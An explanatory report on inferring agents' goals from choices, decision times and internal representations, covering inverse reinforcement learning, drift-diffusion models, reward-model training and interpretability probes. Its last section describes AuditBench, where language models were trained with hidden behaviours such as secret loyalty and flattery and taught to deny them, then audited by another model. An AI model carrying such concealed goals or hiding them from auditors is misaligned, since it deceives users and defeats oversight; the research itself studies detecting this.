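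However, no method can learn the sizes of the rewards from every such learner, because one that settles on the left branch may value it slightly more than the right or far more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the sizes if the learner instead settles into softmax choice and the observer knows both the sharpness of that choice and the sum of the rewards.

### Experts who look different distances ahead

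Experts can share a goal but plan over different horizons. For example, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes. As the rank condition showed, an observer who knows the discount factors of two such experts can use their policies to identify the reward up to a constant. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study the case where the discount factors are unknown.

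In the two-state example, any two different discount factors fit the data. Suppose the true ones are 0 and 0.5, but the observer assumes 0 and 0.9. The equations still have a solution, and the check on the two log-odds still passes, because their sum doesn't depend on the discount factors. But the error in the planning horizon causes an error about the goal. The observer infers that staying in state 1 is worth 0.69 more than staying in state 2, when the true difference is 1.

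Yao and colleagues extend the rank condition to guessed discount factors. A wrong guess can make the equations contradict one another, so that no reward function fits, but it can also produce exactly one fitting reward function that is wrong. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, which makes it harder for any reward function to fit a wrong guess.

In one small environment with two experts, Yao and colleagues found a unique reward function for every pair of discount factors they tried, and about 40% of these functions transferred badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in that environment and two others. The experts were simulated softmax agents with identical goals, and their exact policies were known. If two real doctors disagreed about how bad a failed attempt is, the observer could mistake part of their disagreement for a difference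 in patience.

### Experts who fall short by a stated amount

Less skilled experts can help even if the observer has no model of their mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) combine one optimal expert with others whose policies fall short of the optimal value by at most a known amount. Their example is a racing team that observes both its professional and its less experienced drivers.

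Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal agent always goes left at the fork. The left branch could then be better by anything from 0 to 1. If a second agent always goes right and is known to lose at most 0.2 by doing so, the difference must be between 0 and 0.2. The second agent's mistake narrows the range because the observer knows the most that agent could lose by it.

Poiani and colleagues prove the general version. Every reward function that fits the optimal expert consists of a potential-shaping term and a loss of zero or more for each action the expert never takes. For each less skilled expert, the expected discounted total of these losses can't exceed the bound on how far that expert falls short of optimal. The bound therefore limits how bad an action can be only if the less skilled expert takes it and the optimal one does not. A less skilled expert adds no information if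 it copies the optimal one or if its bound is very loose. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the feasible reward set never takes less data with these additional experts than with the optimal expert alone, and can take much more when the less skilled experts behave very randomly.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the assumption of an optimal expert. They specify a bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, then keep all the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its bound. They require rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1 so that the bounds have a fixed scale.

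Suppose an agent at the fork goes left 73% of the time and loses at most 0.1 on average. If left is better, the agent makes a mistake 27% of the time, so left can be better by at most 0.1 / 0.27 = 0.37. If right is better, it can be better by at most 0.1 / 0.73 = 0.14. Suppose a second agent goes left 95% of the time and loses at most 0.02. This lowers the limit for right to 0.02 / 0.95 = 0.02, while the limit for left stays at 0.37. Together, the two imperfect agents almost rule out a preference for right.

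Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible reward set. The set must shrink if the new demonstrator's bound is less than the share of its time spent on previously unseen state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. For example, if 10 pairs have already been seen and the new demonstrator spends 30% of its time on others, a bound below 0.03 guarantees that the set shrinks.

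They also give two conditions, either of which ensures that truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward function. The first is that some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared loss. The second is that, under every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator's loss exceeds its bound. The second condition can hold even if all the demonstrators are poor, but it requires bounds close to their actual losses.

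In a simulation of the second case, each demonstrator knew how to use only one of 20 shortcuts across a grid. The loss that the learned reward function assigned to optimal behaviour fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a method based on softmax choice, the loss fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators often did.

The bounds are hard to set because they describe how much of the true reward each demonstrator loses, and the true reward is what the observer is trying to find. A racing team can measure how much slower its junior drivers are, but using lap times to set the bounds assumes that the drivers care only about speed. The observer could also measure losses on tasks with known goals and assume that they would be similar on the new task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest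 starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking how well the learned rewards perform on separate data, but this check also requires some measure of good performance.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal and so satisfies any bound, which means the observer cannot tighten the bounds until no reward function fits. With a bound of 0.01 for the 73% agent, left could be better by at most 0.04, so an agent that cared a great deal about the left branch but often took the wrong one would look almost indifferent. To choose among the remaining reward functions, Kim and colleagues pick one that makes the demonstrators look as good as possible compared with a baseline known to be poor, such as random behaviour. They also suggest adding inequalities when the observer knows that one demonstrator does better than another. The assumption of steady improvement supplies such inequalities,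 and it requires only a ranking of budgets, not the size of anyone's losses.

### When a larger budget makes things worse

Extra time can lead an agent to attempt something it is unlikely to finish. Suppose a student with one week writes a short paper and finishes it 90% of the time. With two weeks, the student attempts a long paper and finishes it only 20% of the time. If a short paper is worth 1 to the student, a long one 2 and no paper 0, the expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.4. An observer who knows that a short paper is worth 1 and no paper 0, and assumes that more time never lowers the expected value, will conclude that a long paper is worth at least 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The observer has mistaken the student's overconfidence for a strong preference for long papers. Seeing the student finish 80% of long papers with four weeks wouldn't correct the error, because the extra time helps whether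 a long paper is worth 2 or 4.5.

Language models sometimes do worse the longer they reason. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so it constructed tasks to find out when longer reasoning does harm. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model's performance collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, but after training that rewarded good reasoning steps, longer reasoning improved performance. An observer who assumed that longer reasoning always helps would have concluded that the untrained model preferred wrong answers. Observers therefore have to test this assumption for each agent, preferably on tasks with known goals that resemble the task in question.

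*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' errors are consistent or scattered. It divides the average error into squared bias, which measures how far the model's typical answer is from the target, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose one student always submits papers two days late, while another submits them two days early half the time and two days late the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first student's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

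Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and variance as incoherence. But consistent errors don't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, because the student who is always two days late may want to be late or may just plan badly. Scattered errors don't prove good intentions either, since an agent that doesn't care may answer at random. The experimenter also chooses the target, and Hägele and colleagues restricted most of their measurements to tasks with a clear target, such as science questions and programming problems with automatic tests.

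Hägele and colleagues avoid part of this problem in one experiment by choosing the objective themselves. They trained neural networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

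Averaging several answers to the same question also helps separate the two kinds of error. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An observer can therefore find the errors that remain after averaging, then check whether a larger budget removes them. An error that remains after both could reflect a goal, or a false belief that more thinking doesn't correct.

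When the experimenters raised the reasoning budget, scores improved and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. But when a model happened to reason longer than usual on a question, its accuracy was about the same and its errors were much more scattered. The assumption of steady improvement is therefore safer when an experimenter sets the reasoning budget than when an agent chooses how long to reason.

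## How long each decision takes

An observer who can't control how long an agent thinks may still be able to time it. People usually take longer to choose between two options they value about equally than between one they like and one they don't. The time a decision takes can therefore show how much better one option seemed, which the choice alone does not.

### Why the percentages are not enough

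Suppose the left branch at the fork looks muddy on 27% of trips. On those trips it seems worse than the right branch by 4, and on the other 73% it seems better by 1. The agent always takes the branch that seems better, so it goes left 73% of the time. But the average difference is 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.35, so a helper who had to close one branch for good should close the left one. An observer who assumed softmax choice with a sharpness of 1 would infer a difference of +1 and close the right one.

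In economists' random utility models, the difference in value an agent perceives between two options is a fixed difference plus noise that averages zero. The observer wants to know the fixed part, but choice frequencies show only how often the total is positive. An observer who uses the softmax rule can infer the fixed part by assuming the noise has one particular symmetric shape. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) restate a result known to specialists that if the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options.

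They also show that skewed noise can arise naturally. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, so a prize of 20 is worth 20^α times as much as a prize of 1, where α is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. The person takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the ticket is worth at most 0.83 less than the sure payment and as much as 2.31 more, and on average it is worth 0.05 more.

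Timing an agent's decisions can help an observer estimate the average difference in value between its options. But the observer can't tell from timing whether the variation around that average comes from real conditions, such as mud, or from the agent's misjudgement, and so can't tell which choices were mistakes.

### What the times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a decision is faster when the perceived difference is larger in either direction. They don't need to know how much faster. They prove that the agent prefers left, on average, if at every time t

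P(left by time t) ≥ P(right by time t)

Here P(left by time t) is the share of all trips on which the agent has gone left within t seconds. The agent decides within t seconds if and only if the perceived difference is at least some size k. So if the inequality holds for every t, then for every k, differences of at least k favour left at least as often as they favour right. The average difference is the sum, over all k, of the gap between these two frequencies, so it can't favour right.

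The table shows two agents that both go left 73% of the time.

| Decided within | Agent A: left | Agent A: right | Agent B: left | Agent B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 seconds | 45% | 8% | 25% | 26% |
| 4 seconds | 65% | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Any time | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |

Agent A's right turns are slow, so they came from small differences. If the inequality also holds between the times shown, A prefers left whatever the shape of the noise. Agent B's right turns are quick, and the inequality fails at 1 and 2 seconds. If decisions in the four time bands correspond to differences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, from fastest to slowest, left is better for B by 0.58 on average. If the fastest decisions instead correspond to a difference of 10, right is better by 0.32. Both accounts fit B's choices and times, so the observer can't tell which direction B prefers.

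By itself, the condition can never show that an agent prefers the option it chooses less often, because the inequality must also hold at the end. A chain of comparisons can show this. If the times reveal that an agent prefers x to y and y to z, the agent must prefer x to z, even if it picks z over x more than half the time.

Decision times do not rule out a sign flip in the inferred goals. They depend only on the size of the perceived difference between the branches, so an agent with the opposite goals that always took the branch that seemed worse would make the same choices at the same speeds. The theorem excludes such an agent by assumption.

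### Predicting choices nobody has seen

With stronger assumptions, the observer can predict choices between options that the agent has never compared. If the noise is symmetric, an agent that chooses tea over water more than half the time must prefer tea, and its response times show how strongly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, measure this strength by the time at which the agent has chosen tea on half of all occasions. On those occasions, tea's perceived advantage was at least its average, so a shorter time means a larger average advantage. If this time is 2 seconds for tea against water and 3 seconds for coffee against water, the agent prefers tea to coffee.

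If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, the observer can predict how often the agent will choose one option over another. Suppose the agent chooses tea over water 80% of the time and coffee over water 60% of the time, and has chosen tea over water within 3 seconds on 65% of all occasions. On those occasions, tea's perceived advantage over water was larger than coffee's average advantage over water. This happens exactly as often as the agent would choose tea over coffee, so the observer predicts 65%. A softmax model, which assumes the exact shape of the noise, would predict 73% from the 80% and 60% alone.

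Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) added a test on data to the published version of their paper. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report in *Time is Knowledge* that the condition that allows any shape of noise revealed a preference in slightly more than 60% of the cases where people's choices varied. The method for unseen pairs correctly predicted 81% of choices between snacks. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tried it on two sets of choices between gambles, and it predicted 76% and 72% correctly. The best of the standard models, which assume a formula for people's attitudes to risk, reached 60% and 59%. The method's advantage disappeared when they also assumed that the noise had the same shape for every pair.

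In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used decision times to test whether a well-known anomaly is a mistake. Most people prefer a sure 16 to an 80% chance of 21. When both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, many people switch to the larger prize. The switch violates expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and other economists had argued that random error could explain it. In the new experiment, 115 students chose from each of 18 pairs of gambles 11 times. The condition revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases, and the revealed preferences often included the switch.

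Random error therefore can't account for the switch, but a consistent error still can. Someone who always overrates certainty perceives the same average difference as someone who truly values it. Response times help separate that average from the noise around it, but the average includes any steady bias.

Removing a steady bias requires a further assumption about that bias. Benkert and colleagues correct for defaults, which pull people towards one option. They compare people who face opposite defaults and assume that both defaults pull equally hard on someone who is indifferent. In a dataset that also included a neutral version of the choice, their estimate of people's true preferences was very accurate.

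### Evidence that builds up to a bound

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how a decision might take shape. The agent keeps a running tally of evidence that starts at 0. At each moment the tally moves by a steady drift, μ, plus random jitter. The agent goes left when the tally reaches an upper bound, B, and right when it reaches −B. If the jitter has a standard deviation of 1 over one second, then

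log( P(left) / P(right) ) = 2 × μ × B

average decision time = (B / μ) × tanh(μ × B)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the drift is proportional to the difference in reward, the first equation is the softmax rule, with the bound acting as the sharpness. Going left 73% of the time means that μ × B = 0.5, which is the ambiguity from the start of the report. The average time supplies the second equation, and the observer can solve for both unknowns.

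| | Quick agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left | 73% | 73% |
| Average decision time | 1 second | 4 seconds |
| Drift μ | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Bound B | 1.04 | 2.08 |

The quick agent has clearer evidence for left but decides after gathering little of it, while the slow agent has weaker evidence and waits for more. The observer can test the model's prediction that the quick agent would go left 88% of the time if it became as cautious as the slow one.

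Timing an agent's decisions lets an observer separate its caution (how much evidence it needs before choosing) from its drift (how quickly it accumulates that evidence). But drift still depends on both how much the agent cares about the options and how well it tells them apart. To separate these two, the observer could measure how well the agent tells the options apart on a task with a known goal.

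Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from a drift-diffusion agent always satisfy their condition for the option the drift favours, even if the bounds narrow over time. An observer who accepts the model can therefore use the more cautious condition and still learn which option the agent prefers.

Decision times are also informative when choices don't vary. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, used them to rank people who had all chosen the same option by how strongly they preferred it. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, estimated people's patience without looking at what they chose. Someone who takes longest to choose between $50 today and $60 in a month probably values them about equally, which gives an estimate of their discount factor.

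### Learning from human raters

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. The usual method, Bradley–Terry, assumes softmax choice with a sharpness of 1. Most raters see each pair only once, so developers can't judge how strongly a rater prefers an answer by how often the rater picks it.

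Some earlier methods filled this gap by fitting a drift-diffusion model to the raters' times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the times. They group the comparisons, for example by rater, and rank those in each group from fastest to slowest. Suppose a rater makes one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the reward model gives the chosen answers leads of a and c over the rejected ones. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the observed ranking:

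e^a / (e^a + e^c + 1) × e^c / (e^c + 1)

The 1s stand for an imaginary comparison with a lead of zero. This comparison always ranks last, which pushes a and c above zero. With a single comparison, the formula becomes e^a / (e^a + 1), the usual Bradley–Terry probability.

In tests on simulated choices and decision times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same accuracy, even though the simulated raters worked at different speeds. Performance fell markedly when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, so the improvement came from the information in them.

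Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four ratings for each comparison. Ranking by response time performed poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included answering other questions, such as why the rater preferred an answer. Ranking by how far the four raters agreed worked better. It raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. So the ranking method works when the signal is good, but the evidence that response times help train reward models comes from simulations. Agreement among raters also differs from strength of preference, because four people can agree on a preference that each of them holds only slightly.

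### When times mislead

Recorded times include reading, looking and clicking. If the quick agent spends half of its second at the fork reading the signpost, its drift is 0.68, not 0.48. In an experiment reported in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), people could choose one or both of two pairs of gift cards. They took 5.8 seconds on average when they chose one and 7.6 when they chose both. Choosing one may have been easier because they clearly preferred it, but Gerasimou points out that they also had fewer boxes to tick.

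Difficulty can change what people choose as well as how long they take. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, asked 300 people to choose between taking money and giving money to someone else. Some had to work out the amounts from sums. This group responded less to the amounts and gave more often, as if they were more generous. But a similar shift appeared when they only had to say which of the two numbers was larger, so the arithmetic probably caused much of it. An observer who saw them hesitate over a sum might also wrongly conclude that they were almost indifferent between the options.

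Differences in people's speed can mislead an observer who pools their decisions. If the people who prefer right are also slow, their right turns will look like weak preferences. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's time by the time they take on a neutral question, such as one about their age. The observer can handle fatigue by comparing only decisions from the same session. Random variation in speed does less harm. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of models with symmetric noise, their condition still identifies the preferred option if the variation is unrelated to the perceived difference between the options.

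One option may also be quicker to choose for reasons unrelated to its value, such as having a closer button. Benkert and colleagues recommend checking whether the conclusion still holds after a plausible correction for this. If agent A's right turns take twice as long as equally easy left turns, halving the right-turn times raises the share of right turns within 1 second from 2% to 8%, still well below the 20% for left.

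Habit is harder to detect. An agent that goes left at once out of habit, and turns right only when it stops to think, will have decision times like agent A's. The condition then suggests that the agent prefers left. But the agent would turn right more often if it had more time, and if extra thinking helps, this suggests that it prefers right. The conflict shows that at least one of the two assumptions is false for this agent.

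Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that some version of their model fits any choices and decision times for a single pair of options, so timing one pair can't expose such errors. With three or more options, the revealed preferences might form a cycle, which would show that something is wrong.

The method fails without warning when a program does the same amount of computing for every decision. Its decision times vary only with the load on the machine, so they don't depend on whether it turns left or right. The condition then holds automatically for whichever branch the program takes more often. In the muddy example, the observer would conclude that the agent prefers left even though right is better on average. The observer can detect this problem by timing the agent on choices where the difference in value is already known, and checking that its decisions get faster as the difference grows.

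## Looking inside the agent

Decision times don't help when a program does the same amount of computing for every choice, but the observer may be able to read the program itself. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice can call or fold, and either choice ends the hand. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, although Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big, which in this hand is the exact opposite goal.

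Two different programs would both make this call:

- The card-reading program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%.
- The Bob-reading program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

Both programs call, one because the cards suggest that Alice will almost certainly win, and the other because Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose. Anyone who read the code would conclude that Alice wants money in the first program and wants Bob to win in the second.

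Watching more hands could also separate these two programs, because the Bob-reading one would fold if Bob played timidly. But an observer can infer a goal from code only if they know what its variables stand for. Suppose the Bob-reading program computes 0.2 from Bob's behaviour. If that number is Alice's chance of winning, she calls in order to lose. If it is Bob's chance of winning, she calls in order to win, because she takes his confidence for a bluff. Both readings fit every line of the code and every hand she will ever play, so even an observer who sees the whole mechanism can't rule out a version of the sign flip. A variable name the observer could trust would show which reading is right, but human brains don't have variable names.

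An observer can learn more by assuming that the agent's beliefs are mostly true. If Alice usually loses when the number is low, the number probably stands for her chance of winning.

### Mechanism and labels

An observer can know an agent at three levels. Black-box knowledge covers only its policy. White-box knowledge adds the agent's internal parts and how they affect one another. Structured white-box knowledge also includes correct labels for those parts, such as "beliefs" and "preferences".

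Complete knowledge of an agent's policy does not reveal its mechanism, since many mechanisms produce the same policy, if only because a program can contain steps that change nothing. Looking inside the agent reveals the mechanism, but many sets of labels fit it. Suppose observations feed into two modules, and both feed into a third that selects the action. The two modules might hold beliefs and preferences, but swapping their labels leaves the diagram unchanged. An observer could also treat both modules as wiring and count everything else as action selection, which gives the indifferent planner again. Labeling nearly the whole agent "preferences" gives the greedy planner again.

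To rule out such labels, the observer has to define "preferences" and "beliefs" more fully. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a module that changes with every new observation probably doesn't hold preferences. This is a normative assumption about the agent's parts, and the observer can't derive it from the mechanism alone.

The agent may also have no part that could be called its "preferences". One version of the agent at the fork went left whenever the number for that trip was 73 or lower, so it needs to store only the number 73. An observer can calculate log-odds of 1 from this and describe the agent as preferring left, but no part of the agent does that calculation. One could reply that a useful description needn't match a single part, just as a gas has a pressure although none of its molecules does. In that case, looking inside gives the observer more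 facts that a description must fit, but the observer still has to choose the description.

A program could also calculate something that looks exactly like a preference and then delete it without using it. So the observer has to check what a part of the program does, as well as whether it looks like a preference.

### Finding a plan and changing it

The parts of a neural network, such as a language model, aren't labeled either. When a network processes an input, each unit outputs a number called its activation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as an interpretable property that a network encodes, formally a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected features that performs a task. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so an observer can't simply label the units one by one.

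A search for beliefs, goals or plans in a network usually has three steps:

1. Choose something the agent would have to represent if it had a certain belief, goal or plan.
2. Train a probe, which is a simple program that tries to predict this thing from the activations. Compare it with a probe that sees only the agent's input.
3. Change the representation and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

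Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar procedure to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards and had no built-in model of the game. Other researchers had found that such networks play better with extra computing time, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

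For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. The simplest probes used only the activations for that square and had just 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. They did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations.

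When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the arrows first traced a short, impossible route and then a longer one that worked. The network seemed to search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. The researchers could make the agent form and carry out different plans by changing the representations.

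A decoded plan can help separate goals from competence. If an agent leaves a box stuck in a corner just after planning a route to a target, the stuck box was probably a mistake. But the probes were trained on what the agent later did, so a mismatch between the decoded plan and the outcome may be the probe's error rather than the agent's. The decoded plan also can't rule out the sign flip.

### A language model's map of a maze

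*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to examine whether an agent fails because it doesn't care or because it has false beliefs. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. A move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on the model's internal map, so the researchers tried to decode that map.

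On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% of squares correctly. A small neural network used as a probe identified 75.7%, its best result for any grid size. Its maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several squares nearby and often missed walls. Even on 15-by-15 grids, the best single guess for each position was less than two steps off on average.

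The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The model made one of these moves 82.5% of the time. Of its moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from false beliefs rather than from indifference to the goal.

One reason for caution is that a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would also make some errors look sensible, perhaps up to half of them in an open grid, where two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, at about 87% on average. The researchers think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit but also gave any move more chances to count as right.

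The probes were also trained on the true mazes, which assumes that the model's beliefs are mostly accurate. If the model always placed the goal one square too far to the left, a probe could learn to correct the shift, and the decoded map would show the goal in the right place. This method can therefore hide consistent false beliefs, the kind an observer most needs to distinguish from goals.

The causal test was mostly negative. Changing one layer's activations at the text positions where the probes had read the map did not affect the model's moves. Changing all layers at once did, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the move. The probes therefore found information about the maze, but did not show that the model used it from the positions where they found it.

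A probe's results also depend on when the observer uses it. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterward. A separate decoder for the model's coming moves predicted the next one correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterward. But sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, when the decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

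The same model was biased towards keys, even when they were useless. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves in those mazes went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

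The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could describe this as a second goal, a false belief that the key would help, or a habit. A probe might distinguish these explanations, for example by finding a door on the model's internal map where none exists. But the map probes had no category for keys or doors, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

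### Many explanations of one network

Passing every test is weak evidence for an explanation if other explanations pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

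Several algorithms compute this function. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and then excludes the case where both are. Another checks whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and accepts either. They always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so an observer has to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

In one of two searches, Méloux and colleagues started from the network and looked for circuits that computed XOR without error when run alone. They found 85 such circuits. On average, each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

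They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they ran the network on one input, replaced those units' activations with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring explanations that use fewer units did not narrow the choice to one.

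Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope for agents that use the same parts for many tasks, but such agents are also much larger, and it is unclear whether the reduction would outweigh the effect of their size. Méloux and colleagues could not count every explanation in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

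They point out that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It need not matter to someone looking for a goal either, if all the remaining explanations imply the same goal. The goal would then be identifiable even though the mechanism was not. But if a unit represents Alice's chance of winning under one explanation and Bob's under another, a helper can't ignore the difference.

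### How freely the observer may translate

In large networks, a variable is often spread over many units. Researchers look for it using an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate with its value for a different input, convert back, and run the rest of the network. If the output always changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

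Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the alignment map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm can then be mapped onto any network that solves the same task. The proof's most important assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every output. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.

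Under these assumptions, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the replacement, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The test always passes because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer. This result resembles the theorem that any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, even though these models couldn't do the task.

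Two restrictions made the test more informative. Linear maps gave a near-perfect match only once a model had learned the task. A flexible map trained on some names failed when tested on others. Testing on new cases is therefore a useful safeguard, though it can't guarantee that the explanation is right.

Using only linear maps assumes that the network stores information linearly, which some networks apparently don't do. In the maze experiment, the linear probe missed much of what the neural network probe found. An observer who uses only linear methods may therefore miss the agent's beliefs. A more flexible method may find them, but the observer then has to check how much of the answer the method computed itself. The maze researchers checked this by enlarging their decoder of future moves. Its predictions did not consistently improve, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the mazes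 itself.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can mislead by joining two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output. The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the inputs separate clearly enough along the first direction.

Suppose Alice runs the card-reading program, but one direction in her brain activity registers whether Bob looks confident and another controls whether she calls. An observer could combine the two directions, so that replacing "Bob looks confident" with "Bob looks timid" also pushed her towards folding. The intervention would have exactly the effect the Bob-reading program predicts, even though she normally ignores Bob when deciding.

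Something similar happened with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, when it added two-digit numbers. The researchers looked for the step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens. In 27 + 64, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, and they found a linear map that produced such changes. When they deleted the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model didn't need those directions to add, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

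An observer who thinks they have found a goal inside an agent should also delete it and check whether the agent stops pursuing it. If the agent does stop, the cause may still be a loss of competence. Suppose Alice calls in poker when Bob looks confident because she wants to please him. If she stops doing this after the deletion, she may have lost her wish to please him or her ability to read him. The observer could tell which by giving her a task with a known goal that requires reading Bob, such as paying her to guess whether he is bluffing.

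### Searching for planted behaviour

With most agents, nobody can check whether an inspection reached the right answer. Researchers can get around this by planting something in a model and asking an investigator to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. They combined two methods of planting each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models.

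The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
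| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the investigator starts and the model completes | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

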